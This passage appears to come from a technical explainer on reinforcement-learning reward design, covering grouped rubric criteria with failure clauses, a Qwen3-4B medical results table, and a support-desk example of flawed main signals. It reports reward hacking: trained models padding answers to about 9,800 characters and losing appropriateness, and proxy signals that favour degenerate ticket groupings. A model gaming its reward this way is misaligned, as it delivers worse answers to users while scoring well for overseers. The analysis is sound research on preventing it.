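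Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. These clauses can catch mistakes that no original criterion mentions. In the edit test described earlier, adding a needless high-risk test hardly changed the additive reward but lowered the new one by 5.8 points.

Suppose the policy meets each criterion independently, criterion j with probability p_j. Raising p_i, for a criterion in group k, then increases the expected reward at the rate

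(W_k / W) × the product of p_j over the other criteria in the group,

where W_k is the group's weight and W the total. Take a group with five equal criteria and 40% of the total weight. Under a sum, each criterion always pays 0.08. In the group, it pays 0.025 if the policy meets each of the others half the time, and 0.26 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. An isolated easy criterion is worth little, while the last missing one is worth a lot.

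The medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups, most failure clauses removed | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| Groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Original list, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

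Grouping the criteria recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, and it also improved coverage. Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Putting all the criteria in one group weakened the learning signal, because every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of GRPO's groups of answers.

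Groups of criteria can still compensate for one another because their rewards are added together. An answer that fails the group on urgency can earn credit from the others, and adding material still raises the reward. The model's answers averaged 9,800 characters after training, up from 3,000 before. Appropriateness fell more slowly than with the weighted sum but kept falling. In a repeat of the training, it was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, one mostly preferred the trained model and the other mostly preferred the untrained one.

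### When the main signal is flawed

The support desk has three signals that it could use as the main one, and none is a good choice. The table extends the gate to several secondary signals, each with λ = 1, and adds a version that uses the pair-based F1 from hand-sorted tickets as the main signal:

| Grouping | Size as main | Cohesion as main | Alignment as main | F1 as main | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
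| Correct grouping | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Twelve single tickets | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| One group of ten and two single tickets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Groups by shared wording | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Crediting the other scores only when a size requirement is met removes the reward for putting each ticket in its own group, but grouping by shared wording still ranks first. If the requirement is on cohesion or alignment instead, the correct grouping ranks last. Only F1 ranks the groupings correctly, and the desk can compute it only for tickets that staff have already sorted.

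The drift test would select size because training on it would cause the least drift. Training on size alone would mostly replace single tickets with correct groupings, with a KL divergence of about 0.5. Training on cohesion or alignment alone would lead to single tickets, with a divergence of about 1.0. Size is the best of the three signals, but it can't detect grouping by shared wording. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift does not guarantee agreement with true quality. Drift depends on how rare an output was before training, so the test can also miss a bad habit the starting policy already has.

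The main signal may also be wrong without anyone noticing. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) covers training without known correct answers, where an answer earns secondary credit only if it agrees with the majority of the policy's own samples. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, they all earn secondary credit. Their main rewards are equal, so the secondary signal determines the whole update, and its weight approximately cancels when GRPO standardises the rewards. If agreement were the only reward, that group would not have changed the policy.

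Sometimes no signal deserves priority. Li and colleagues leave that case to future work, along with the case of several main signals. A secondary quality may also matter most when the main one fails. If a medical reward counted safety only when the diagnosis was correct, a wrong diagnosis would score the same whether the treatment was dangerous or harmless.
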